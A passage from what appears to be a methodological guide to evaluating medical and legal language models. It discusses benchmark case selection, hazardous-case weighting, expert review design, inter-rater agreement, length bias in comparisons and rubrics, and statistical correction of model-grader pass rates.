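Lawyers have no equivalent of the WHO classes, but *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI benchmark with 11 categories of criteria, offers a starting point. Qualified lawyers wrote its 500 legal tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. For every criterion, the lawyer chose one of six levels and then a number of points within that level. The levels run from "Critically Important", which adds 8 to 10 points, to "Critically Detrimental", which subtracts 8 to 10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

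A total score can still hide a severe error. In a scheme of this kind for the company owner with a summons, stating the deadline might earn 10 points and everything else a good answer should contain might earn 40. An answer that covers everything except the deadline would score 40 out of 50, or 80%. An answer that gives the deadline but covers the rest less fully, for 25 points, would score 70%. The first answer scores higher even though it could cause the owner to lose the case, so the evaluator should also report how often each version fails a critical criterion.

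The label "critically important" means that an answer without the element would fail to address the question, not that the omission would cause serious harm. A firm could add a second label for criteria that, if missed, could make a client lose a right, a claim, a large sum of money or their liberty. *PLawBench* (2026) takes a step towards this by basing its criteria on the legal risks of each task, from consulting with a member of the public to analysing a case and drafting a document.

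*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) uses tasks from Harvey LAB, a larger, open collection of more than 1,200 legal tasks with source documents and criteria written by hand. One due-diligence task has 73 criteria, including whether the summary gives the correct total contract value of $43.2 million. A firm that does mergers can learn more from such a task than from a bar-exam question, though its own lawyers would still have to decide which omissions would be severe.

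### Ordinary cases and rare dangers

The simplest way to choose cases is to take a random sample of the questions that people ask in the intended setting. Such a sample has the right mix of topics, spelling mistakes and missing details, and the model's error rate on it estimates the rate in practice. Few evaluators have done this. A review cited in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. In the accompanying interview, the computer scientist Deborah Raji suggests collecting the queries people enter during pilots, and also red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

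A test set needs both a random sample of questions and a set of deliberately chosen dangerous cases, because the random sample will contain few dangerous ones. If a hazard occurs in one question in 500, a random sample of 1,000 will contain two examples on average, and there is about a 13% chance that it will contain none. Even two examples are too few for an evaluator to learn how a model handles the hazard.

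The solution is to include extra hazardous cases on purpose and correct for them afterwards. Among the 1,000 invented cases, 900 are routine and 100 contain a hazard. Suppose A's 10 severe errors consist of 4 in routine cases and 6 in hazardous ones, and B's 20 consist of 5 and 15. If only 2% of questions in practice contain a hazard, the expected rates are

A: 0.98 × 4/900 + 0.02 × 6/100 ≈ 5.6 per 1,000

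B: 0.98 × 5/900 + 0.02 × 15/100 ≈ 8.4 per 1,000

With a limit of 10 in 1,000, B fails on the raw count of 20 but passes after the correction. Both figures are rough because they rest on so few errors, but they show that a tolerable rate means little unless the claim also specifies the mix of cases. One limit may not be enough, because B makes a severe error in 15% of the hazardous cases, and a clinic could reasonably reject that rate however rare the hazard is. The clinic can set a separate limit for those cases, provided it does so in advance.

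### Cases that are hard for one company's models

Adding cases because they are dangerous is different from adding them because a particular model got them wrong. Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of 1,000 cases, with 40 failures in common. To make the test harder, an evaluator gives each case the first model failed a weight of 3.5. The first model now fails 350 of 1,250 weighted cases, or 28%. The second fails 200, or 16%, and appears much better even though neither model has changed.

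HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's newer test for clinicians' questions. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

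OpenAI's special version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0, and the ordinary version scored 48.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. To the extent that OpenAI's models determined which cases were hard, the selection lowered their scores, and their lead over Claude on ordinary questions would be larger. If other companies' models also helped determine it, the disadvantage would be spread more evenly. The Decoder doesn't say whose models set the difficulty, so readers can't correct for this effect. OpenAI also wrote the test, which may favour its models in other ways.

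These scores are shares of the available rubric points, adjusted for the length of the answer (*InclusionMed*, 2026), not percentages of correct answers. The doctors' 43.7 therefore doesn't mean they got more than half the cases wrong.

Scores on the original HealthBench depend heavily on which cases are selected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the "Hard" subset contains 1,000 cases that most models still failed when OpenAI released it. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on the full test and 0.0 on the hard cases, while GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2 and 46.2. GPT-5's lead over o3, an earlier reasoning model, was 7.4 points on the full test and 14.6 on the hard cases. Part of the wider gap may be real, since hard cases separate strong models better, but part may come from choosing cases that earlier models had failed.

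A hospital can make the same mistake if it compares models A and B on questions from its complaints file, where staff recorded A's errors. B will almost certainly look better, because the file contains none of the questions that only B gets wrong. Akyürek and colleagues reduced this problem by using the average score of 20 models from many developers to rank their tasks by difficulty. The hospital could select difficult cases without looking at either model's answers, for example by asking specialists which questions junior doctors tend to get wrong.

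### Missing information

Test cases are usually tidier than real questions. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models identified medical conditions. With complete descriptions written by doctors, the models were right 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions, and to 64% when the information was spread over several messages.

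NOHARM's reviewers added details to some cases so that specialists could agree on an answer. This makes scoring fairer, but clinicians face incomplete information every day, so a test set should keep some cases in which the right response is to ask a question. The patient on warfarin might write only that her knee hurts, and a good answer would ask what medicines she takes before naming a painkiller.

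Evaluators also need a record of the information the model was given. In the discharge study, the notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' summaries. The rest may have come from conversations, decisions on the day of discharge or records outside the notes. A grader who used the physician's summary as the answer key would mark a model down for omitting a follow-up appointment that wasn't in the notes.

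Testing software sometimes drops part of the conversation. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report that the usual program for running HealthBench Professional passed on only the user's last message. In 115 of the 525 cases, that message was a follow-up. One asked for a table of permitted foods, but the model never saw which diet the user meant. Passing on the whole conversation raised their system's score by 5.0 points with one model grader and 6.3 with another. Both authors work for the company that makes the system, but the difference is several times GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude, so anyone comparing published scores should check this setting first.

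In law, the missing fact may be in the files. One part of Harvey LAB simulates a law firm with 46 fictional clients and 9,288 files. *Recursa* (2026) describes tasks that require a model to find evidence across several documents and decide whether that evidence is complete and current. A model that drafts an otherwise good memo from a superseded version of a contract would fail such a task, but it could pass one in which the evaluator supplies the current version.

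### Leaked cases and altered copies

Test cases can leak into the text that models learn from, and the usual protection is to keep some of them private. Yang and colleagues took their legal tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection. Akyürek and colleagues published their tasks but held back a separate set to check later models for leakage. However, outsiders can't inspect private cases for mistakes.

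Wu and colleagues published 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept 70% private. They then gave two models the public cases and answers, one through its instructions and the other through extra training. Both became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed such a gap. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the public cases, though the comparison couldn't detect a leak of the private ones. A hospital that sends its own cases to a developer's service should get a commitment that the developer won't keep them, or it may be unable to reuse them to test the next version.

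Testing a model on altered copies of a case shows whether it responds to the medicine or the law rather than to the wording. Specialists chose ten changes to each NOHARM case, such as adding an item of medical history, that altered the description but not the correct advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases. If a model sends the patient with black stools to urgent care at age 68 but not at 71, its correct answer to the original case was partly luck.

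Changing a fact that alters the correct answer is just as useful. If the owner with the summons agreed to waive formal service, the deadline is 60 days, and the model's answer should change. Without such cases, a model could look consistent by giving everyone the same cautious advice.

Altered copies don't replace new cases, however. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but results for copies of the same case resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula, 1,100 items in groups of 11 are then worth

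1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183 independent cases, or 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.85) ≈ 116.

Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. A vendor who advertises a test on 1,000 cases should say how many different patients or disputes those cases come from.

### Checking the test against the claim

Construct validity can be checked in practice once the claim and the cases are written down. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that about half of the papers discussed validity and that nearly every one had a weakness in at least one area. Raman and colleagues propose a short list of questions for comparing a test with its intended use. Applying these questions to NOHARM and the clinic's claim about nurses and medicines gives the following result.

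| Question | NOHARM | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question? | A doctor consulting a specialist | A patient |
| Is the necessary information there? | Mostly, since reviewers filled gaps | Often not |
| One message or several? | One | Often several |
| Who makes the final decision? | Scoring treats the model's advice as the complete plan | A nurse, then the patient |
| What is the outcome? | Potential harm, as physicians rate it | What happens to the patient |

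The clinic could still use NOHARM to rule out a version that makes many severe errors even when given a doctor's clear description. But a good result wouldn't establish the clinic's claim, which would also require a sample of its own patients' messages. Better test cases can fix the first three mismatches in the table. The last two depend on what people do with the answers. In the experiment that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, these two lowered accuracy from 64% to 34% when real users took part, which was about half of the total loss.

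## Running an expert review

Before testing what people do with the answers, the organisation in the invented case can have a panel of experts read all 2,000 answers, count each version's severe errors and say which version they prefer. The count depends heavily on how the organisation runs the review, so it should settle the procedure before the review starts.

### Choosing the reviewers

Who counts as an expert depends on the written claim. For the clinic's drafts about medicines, it would be a primary-care physician or a clinical pharmacist, and for the company owner with a summons, a litigator who works in the federal courts. A well-known surgeon or a senior tax partner would have to guess on many of these cases.

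Researchers have matched reviewers to the material in different ways. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each NOHARM case, at least two of them specialists. Yang and colleagues gave all their lawyers the same list of tasks and let them skip any outside their field.

Long experience may matter less than expected. The lawyers in that study compared pieces of legal work that the researchers had designed to be better or worse. Those with four to seven years of practice picked the better piece 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven members, and they may have valued qualities that the researchers hadn't built in. The result gives little support for paying extra to have partners on a panel, though it is no reason to exclude them.

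### Blinding the reviewers and having them answer first

Reviewers, like the judges in a preference vote, shouldn't know which version produced an answer. Removing the name may not be enough, since reviewers can sometimes recognise a version by its layout and phrasing.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models on clinical reasoning in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in April 2026. In one experiment, two physicians and two models listed possible diagnoses for real emergency patients. Software extracted the diagnoses from the text, spelled out the abbreviations and kept the top five. A physician compared 100 of the processed lists with the originals and found one mistake.

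The two graders then guessed whether each list came from a person or a model, and both answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding had worked. But one grader identified the source correctly for 14.8% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.5%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right. An organisation can ask its own reviewers to guess between A and B, and it should check how often they are right when they do guess.

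Reviewing answers only in plain text can miss problems caused by the layout, such as a warning that gets lost in it. A sensible compromise is to count errors in plain text and collect preferences on the answers as users will see them.

The same two graders also formed their own view of each patient before grading. They read the whole medical record, including follow-up visits, independently wrote down the final diagnosis and then resolved their differences in person. Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure how much this step changed the grades. However, a reviewer who starts by reading an answer about a patient's painful knee may focus on the knee and overlook that the patient has black stools while taking warfarin and needs urgent care. Writing down the two or three things a good answer must contain before reading it helps prevent this. The step takes time, so an organisation might require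 it only for the 100 hazardous cases.

### How many reviewers, and what to do when they disagree

When two reviewers disagree, a third is needed to settle the disagreement, but that reviewer only has to read the disputed answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating settled 2,537 of the 2,770 answers (91.6%) that earlier ratings had left unresolved.

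Brodeur and colleagues settled some disagreements by discussion and others by asking a third physician. Discussion can bring out a fact that one reviewer overlooked, but it can also let the more senior or more persuasive reviewer decide the outcome. The organisation should therefore record the independent ratings before the reviewers talk.

Majority voting works badly for severe errors because only one reviewer may notice a problem such as a missing warning. Suppose version B's answers contain 20 severe errors and each of three reviewers independently notices 60% of them. If one reviewer's flag is enough, the panel finds about 19 of the errors. If at least two reviewers must agree, it finds about 13. If all three must agree, as NOHARM requires for an error to count as severe, it finds about 4.

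Counting an answer as unsound because one reviewer flagged it produces false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the 980 sound answers, about 58 of them will get at least one flag. The organisation can send every flagged answer to another specialist, who would read fewer than 80 of the 1,000 answers.

How often a grader "agrees with experts" also depends on the rule for counting agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on model graders, cites a study in which the same grader's agreement was 0.83 with at least one expert and 0.51 with the majority.

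### Agreement beyond chance

Reviewers can agree often simply because nearly all the answers are fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each reviewer had handed out the same number of flags at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 answers, each read by two reviewers who flag answers equally often.

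| | Severe errors common | Severe errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag the answer | 43 | 3 |
| Only one flags it | 14 | 14 |
| Neither flags it | 43 | 83 |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In the second set, each reviewer flags 10 answers in 100. By chance, both would flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. They actually agree on 86%, which is hardly better than chance.

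Brodeur and colleagues also found a low kappa despite high agreement. Two physicians agreed on 86% of the model's plans for further tests, but the kappa was only 0.28 because almost every plan got the top mark. They agreed on 84% of its lists of diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.66.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, because kappa can be low when one verdict is rare. Some researchers also report an adjusted kappa that is less sensitive to rare verdicts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, ten physicians agreed on whether answers were correct 84.1% of the time on average, with an ordinary kappa of 0.612 and an adjusted kappa of 0.682. For a yes-or-no question, however, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it can be high simply because most answers get the same verdict, which is the problem kappa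 was meant to solve.

For severe errors, the counts are more informative than any of these statistics. In the second set, 17 answers had a flag from at least one reviewer, and only 3 had flags from both. If the flags are mostly right, a single reviewer would have missed many of the errors.

### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench provides a much larger record of physicians' agreement. Its rubrics give each criterion between −10 and +10 points. To check the scoring, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians.

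OpenAI put the agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so they were unanimous in 77.5%. Both figures can be right, because a measure that gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met" comes out lower than a plain count. Physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting the 77.5% for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

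Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

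Missing information was a clearer cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% of cases in which the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with neither kind of uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question if they know what the patient is asking.

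The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so this finding shouldn't carry too much weight. Physicians also agreed more on clearly good or bad answers than on borderline ones, but this is partly a result of the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas judged an answer's quality from the same votes they used to measure agreement.

Some of the disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. An organisation can easily check for this by mixing a few repeated cases into each reviewer's set.

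The evaluation team can give reviewers the same information the model had and tell them what to assume about anything missing. If a case deliberately leaves out the patient's medicines, the instructions should say whether a good answer has to ask about them. These steps would probably achieve much more than dismissing the harshest reviewer.

### Comparing two answers or scoring each one

A panel can compare two models' answers or score each answer against a rubric. Yang and colleagues tried both methods with the same 51 lawyers. Eleven came from two large US law firms and 40 through Snorkel AI, a data company. They had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included revising an indemnification clause and outlining objections to a subpoena.

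To test the methods, the researchers needed to know which answers were better without asking a judge. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each piece of work at one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The level applied to six qualities, such as completeness, precision and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic. For each task, a lawyer received one piece at each level and either scored all three or compared them in pairs, but not both. This produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

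| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments favouring the better piece | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with their order in the lawyers' pooled judgments on each task. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. Comparisons put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 29 of the 30 tasks. Rubric scores did so in 17, when about 15 would be expected by chance.

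The rubrics did badly mainly because they seldom distinguished the pieces. When Yang and colleagues compared pieces from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" work, the better piece earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer points 10.5% of the time. Removing the penalties from the scores made little difference.

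The comparisons had a serious weakness. The better piece was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer text would have looked like an excellent judge. The researchers therefore generated new versions of the weaker pieces that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers made 300 comparisons with them. These lawyers had preferred the excellent piece 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but preferred it 43.7% of the time when it was the shorter one.

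If being longer helps the excellent piece as much as being shorter hurts it, length contributes 13.3 points, half of the 26.7-point drop. That is about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the original preference exceeded chance. The estimate is imprecise, and other factors could account for anywhere from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues don't call the whole 66% a bias, because a legal analysis may be longer for good reasons, such as covering more exceptions. Rewriting a piece to reach a word count may also change its quality in other ways. They warn that all six qualities rose and fell together in their material, whereas real work is often thorough but unclear, or clear but shallow. Better rubrics might have given better results, and the tasks covered only US law, mostly commercial work. They recommend keeping rubrics where people need to know why one answer is better.

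A more important limit for someone approving a medical or legal model is that the weaker pieces were meant to be less thorough and less precise, but contained no deliberate severe errors. The study therefore shows that comparisons detect general differences in quality, but not that they catch a missing deadline. If only one of two answers mentions the company owner's 21-day deadline, they can't tie on a criterion that checks for it.

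Reviewers can therefore compare A and B on every case and use rubrics only for the hazardous ones. At the median times in the table, three reviewers would need 96 hours to compare A and B on all 1,000 cases. Scoring all 2,000 answers with full rubrics would take them about 473 hours, because each case requires two judgments instead of one. Scoring only the 100 hazardous cases would take about 47 hours, and less if the rubric listed only the critical criteria.

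### What more reviewers can and can't correct

The gap between the 66.9% for a single comparison and the near-perfect order from the pooled comparisons comes from having many judges. If each judge is right with probability p and they judge independently, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer independently has a 0.669 probability of being right, a majority of three is right about 74% of the time, a majority of five about 79%, and a majority of 25 about 96%. A panel can therefore be reliable even when its individual reviewers are only moderately accurate.

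This calculation fails when reviewers share a bias. Suppose that every reviewer prefers the worse answer in 20% of cases because it is longer, but each is still right 66.9% of the time overall. A majority of five reviewers would then be right about 77% of the time, and no panel, however large, could exceed 80%. If the bias is strong enough, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate. In the comparisons with reversed lengths, a lawyer chose the piece intended to be better only 43.7% of the time, and a majority of five such lawyers would choose it only 38% of the time.

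High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Changing the feature suspected of causing the bias can reveal it, as it did when Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths.

### Law professors who preferred the model

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of expert preference. The researchers recruited sixteen contract-law professors from fourteen US law schools who all taught from the same casebook. The professors contributed questions that students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor wrote short answers to some of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM also answered the questions, and NotebookLM could search the casebook.

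The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written the answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give to a student. The models' answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers. All sixteen professors preferred the models' answers overall, and the lowest rate for any of them was 56%. The result was similar for questions about what a case held and for hypothetical disputes that call for judgment.

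Judges could also flag an answer as harmful if it was likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of the professors'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so the best of them did at least as well as the models.

This is much better evidence than votes by anonymous website visitors, because the judges knew the subject, had answered similar questions themselves and didn't know the source of each answer. Their preferences also agreed with a separate measure of harm. The models' advantage remained when the researchers removed answers by professors who had said they weren't very familiar with the question.

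Style explains part of the professors' preference for the models' answers. Longer answers won more often, but the models won more comparisons than length, structure, tone and the other measured features predicted. Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because professors judging the same pair of answers agreed more often than their shared preference for the models would explain. They agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on hypotheticals. The policy figure is persuasive, but the figure for hypotheticals is less so, because two judges who each picked the model three times in four at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

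The study compared models with people, so it can't show that experts would choose the safer of two model versions. Its harm flags apply to teaching, where a misled student can still discover the error before the exam, rather than to advice that a client acts on. The same professors gave the preferences and the flags in a single reading, so an error that a professor overlooked would affect neither.

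Even so, the design is worth copying. Adding a flag takes a reviewer only a few seconds, and the flags would let an organisation see that B won 63% of comparisons but received twice as many harm flags as A.

### A rubric that rewards long lists

Rubrics can also favour longer answers. In the most quoted result from the Science version of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% of the available points on five cases about managing patients, while physicians with conventional resources such as internet search scored 34%. The model's score was 86% in the 2024 version. Two physicians graded the model's answers with rubrics from an earlier study and agreed well (kappa 0.71).

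allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, reprints a critical letter about the paper from Science's website. According to the letter, the rubric's first question, about a patient losing weight, spreads 19 points over 22 items and takes nothing away for unnecessary or wrong tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. A model that lists everything can therefore collect most of the points, while a physician who names the few tests that matter cannot.

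The letter gives another example from a different part of the study. o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The plan still scored 1 out of 2, for "helpful", even though unnecessary tests cost money and some are painful.

Another objection in the letter is that the physicians' 34% came from an earlier publication with different graders. The same problem arises if a hospital scores B this month and compares the result with A's score from last year. Reviewers should grade both versions together, in random order.

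Brodeur and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the letter. The letter acknowledges their warning in the paper that such benchmarks may overstate performance on messy real-world data. It also mentions an exception in the rubric, a question on antibiotics that gives no points for clinically wrong choices.

Other results in the study suggest that long lists can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4, also a language model, scored only 42% with the same rubric. In the emergency-room experiment, o1 and the physicians worked on the same patients, and no list had more than five diagnoses. At triage, when little was known about the patients, o1 found the right diagnosis in 67% of cases and the two physicians in 55% and 50%. By admission, according to the letter, o1's 81.6% was no longer significantly better than the stronger physician's 78.9%. The model's advantage in this experiment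 was real, but far smaller than the gap between 89% and 34%.

Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, an independent expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called the study's evaluation methods "exemplary" and mentioned the blinded comparisons and validated rubrics. But blinding can't correct a rubric that only gives credit for added content. An organisation can test its rubric by adding useless and risky suggestions to a good answer. If the score goes up, the rubric needs penalties or a length limit.

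Even carefully written rubrics can rank the same answers differently. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used clinicians' rubrics to rank the same outputs from a clinical documentation system. Across seven experiments, the median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.38 and 0.57. If there are no ties, two rubrics with these correlations put about 69% to 79% of pairs of outputs in the same order. A second clinician should therefore review a rubric before the organisation uses it to choose between versions of a system.

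### Two opposite rankings of clinical tools

Differences in method can reverse a published ranking. In a June 2026 paper in Nature Medicine, researchers at NYU Langone Health compared two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better throughout. In NOHARM, however, Wu and colleagues found that four clinical tools did better than the leading general models.

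The studies tested different things. According to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the NYU comparison used 500 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, 500 tasks measuring agreement with physicians' judgment, and 100 real questions from clinicians. On the exam questions, Gemini got 97.4% right, GPT 94.2% and the clinical tools about 89%. NOHARM requires a complete plan, including follow-up, which exam questions don't test.

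That can't be the whole explanation, because the general models also won on the 100 real questions. But the scoring there also differed from NOHARM's. Physicians rated those answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. NOHARM scores the individual actions and gives severe errors the most weight. An answer that is clear and nearly complete but leaves out one critical step could do well on the physicians' ratings and badly on NOHARM.

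Test settings also affect the scores. When Wu and colleagues added instructions that encouraged complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the clinical tools stayed ahead as a group. In a smaller test, clinical tools scored lower when people entered the cases by hand than when a program sent them directly. The two tests were run on different dates, so updates to the tools may explain some of that gap. The two studies also tested different sets of general models.

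UpToDate, whose product did poorly in the NYU comparison, objected that the sample was limited and could not be reproduced, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging answers. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but Spichak (2026) reports that the researchers released their rubric for the real questions but only a sample of the questions. NOHARM's researchers also keep most of their cases private, so outsiders can't fully check either ranking.

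Running the same versions of the same products on both sets of questions would show which of these differences matters most. Until someone does that, a hospital choosing between a clinical tool and a general model will learn more from a blinded review of both on its own cases than from either ranking.

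## Using a language model as the grader

Scoring all 2,000 answers in the invented case with full rubrics would take three reviewers about 473 hours in total. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, the scoring would cost between about $59,000 and $473,000, and the organisation would have to pay much of that again when version C appears a few months later. A model grader is far cheaper. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes running nine models through 37 medical benchmarks for at most $1,850 per model, including the cost of the three models that graded the free-text answers.

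The saving from using a model grader is worth little unless the organisation knows how often the grader is wrong, and many researchers don't check. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 healthcare studies that used model graders. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the grader, and the others used a median of three. None of the 49 studies tested whether the grader judged the severity of errors correctly.

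### Checking the grader against experts

The check starts with a random sample of each version's answers, say 200 from A and 200 from B. Experts mark each answer as a pass or a fail without seeing the grader's verdict, and the grader marks the same answers by the same criteria. For each version, the evaluator then calculates the grader's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). The grader then marks the remaining answers alone.

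Overall agreement with the experts can't replace these two figures, because when most answers are good, even a grader that passes every answer will usually agree with the experts.

Suppose the grader passes 80% of a version's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. That 80% includes good answers and bad ones that slipped through:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

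Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

In a set of 1,000 answers, about 727 are good. The grader passes 691 of these and 109 of the 273 bad ones, 800 in total, so its pass rate overstates the share of good answers. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

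The raw figure can also be too low. If 98% of a version's answers were good, the same grader would pass only about 94%, because it wrongly fails one good answer in 20.

Correcting the figure makes it less certain, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the 73% a margin of error of about nine points if it is based on 200 expert-marked answers. The experts' marks on those 200 answers alone would give a margin of about six points, so an organisation that used the grader this way would pay more and get a less precise estimate.

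Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader is more precise than the experts' marks alone. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

A different method makes better use of the same marks. It starts with the experts' pass rate in the sample and adjusts it if the grader passed a larger or smaller share of answers outside the sample than in it. The worse the grader, the smaller the adjustment. In the example, this reduces the margin to about five points, so the grader's verdicts on the other 800 answers are as useful as roughly 85 extra expert marks, a modest saving.

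### How a grader can reverse the order of two versions

Comparing two versions is riskier than scoring one, because the grader may be better at catching one version's errors than the other's. In the table, experts would pass more of A's answers than B's. The grader recognises good answers equally well in both, but B's mistakes sound more convincing, so the grader misses more of them.

| | Version A | Version B |
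|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 78% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate the grader reports | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| Corrected with one specificity of 0.60 for both | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Corrected with each version's own specificity | 78% | 74% |

The raw figures put B ahead of A by 2.6 points. Correcting both versions with the same specificity widens this false lead to 4.7 points. Only correcting each version with its own specificity restores the right order, so evaluators can't simply reuse version A's expert marks for version B.

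Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two graders marked two small models' answers to biology exam questions whose correct answers were known. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. Both margins of error excluded a tie, so a reader would have been confident of the wrong winner. Using separate expert marks for each model, the adjustment method described above identified the right winner but put its lead at about 15 points rather than 4.8.

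The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one had been a warning sign. This number is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect grader, and it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by it, so a low value magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler recommends reporting it for each model and making a weaker claim when it is low or differs between models.

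### Severe errors are too rare for a random sample

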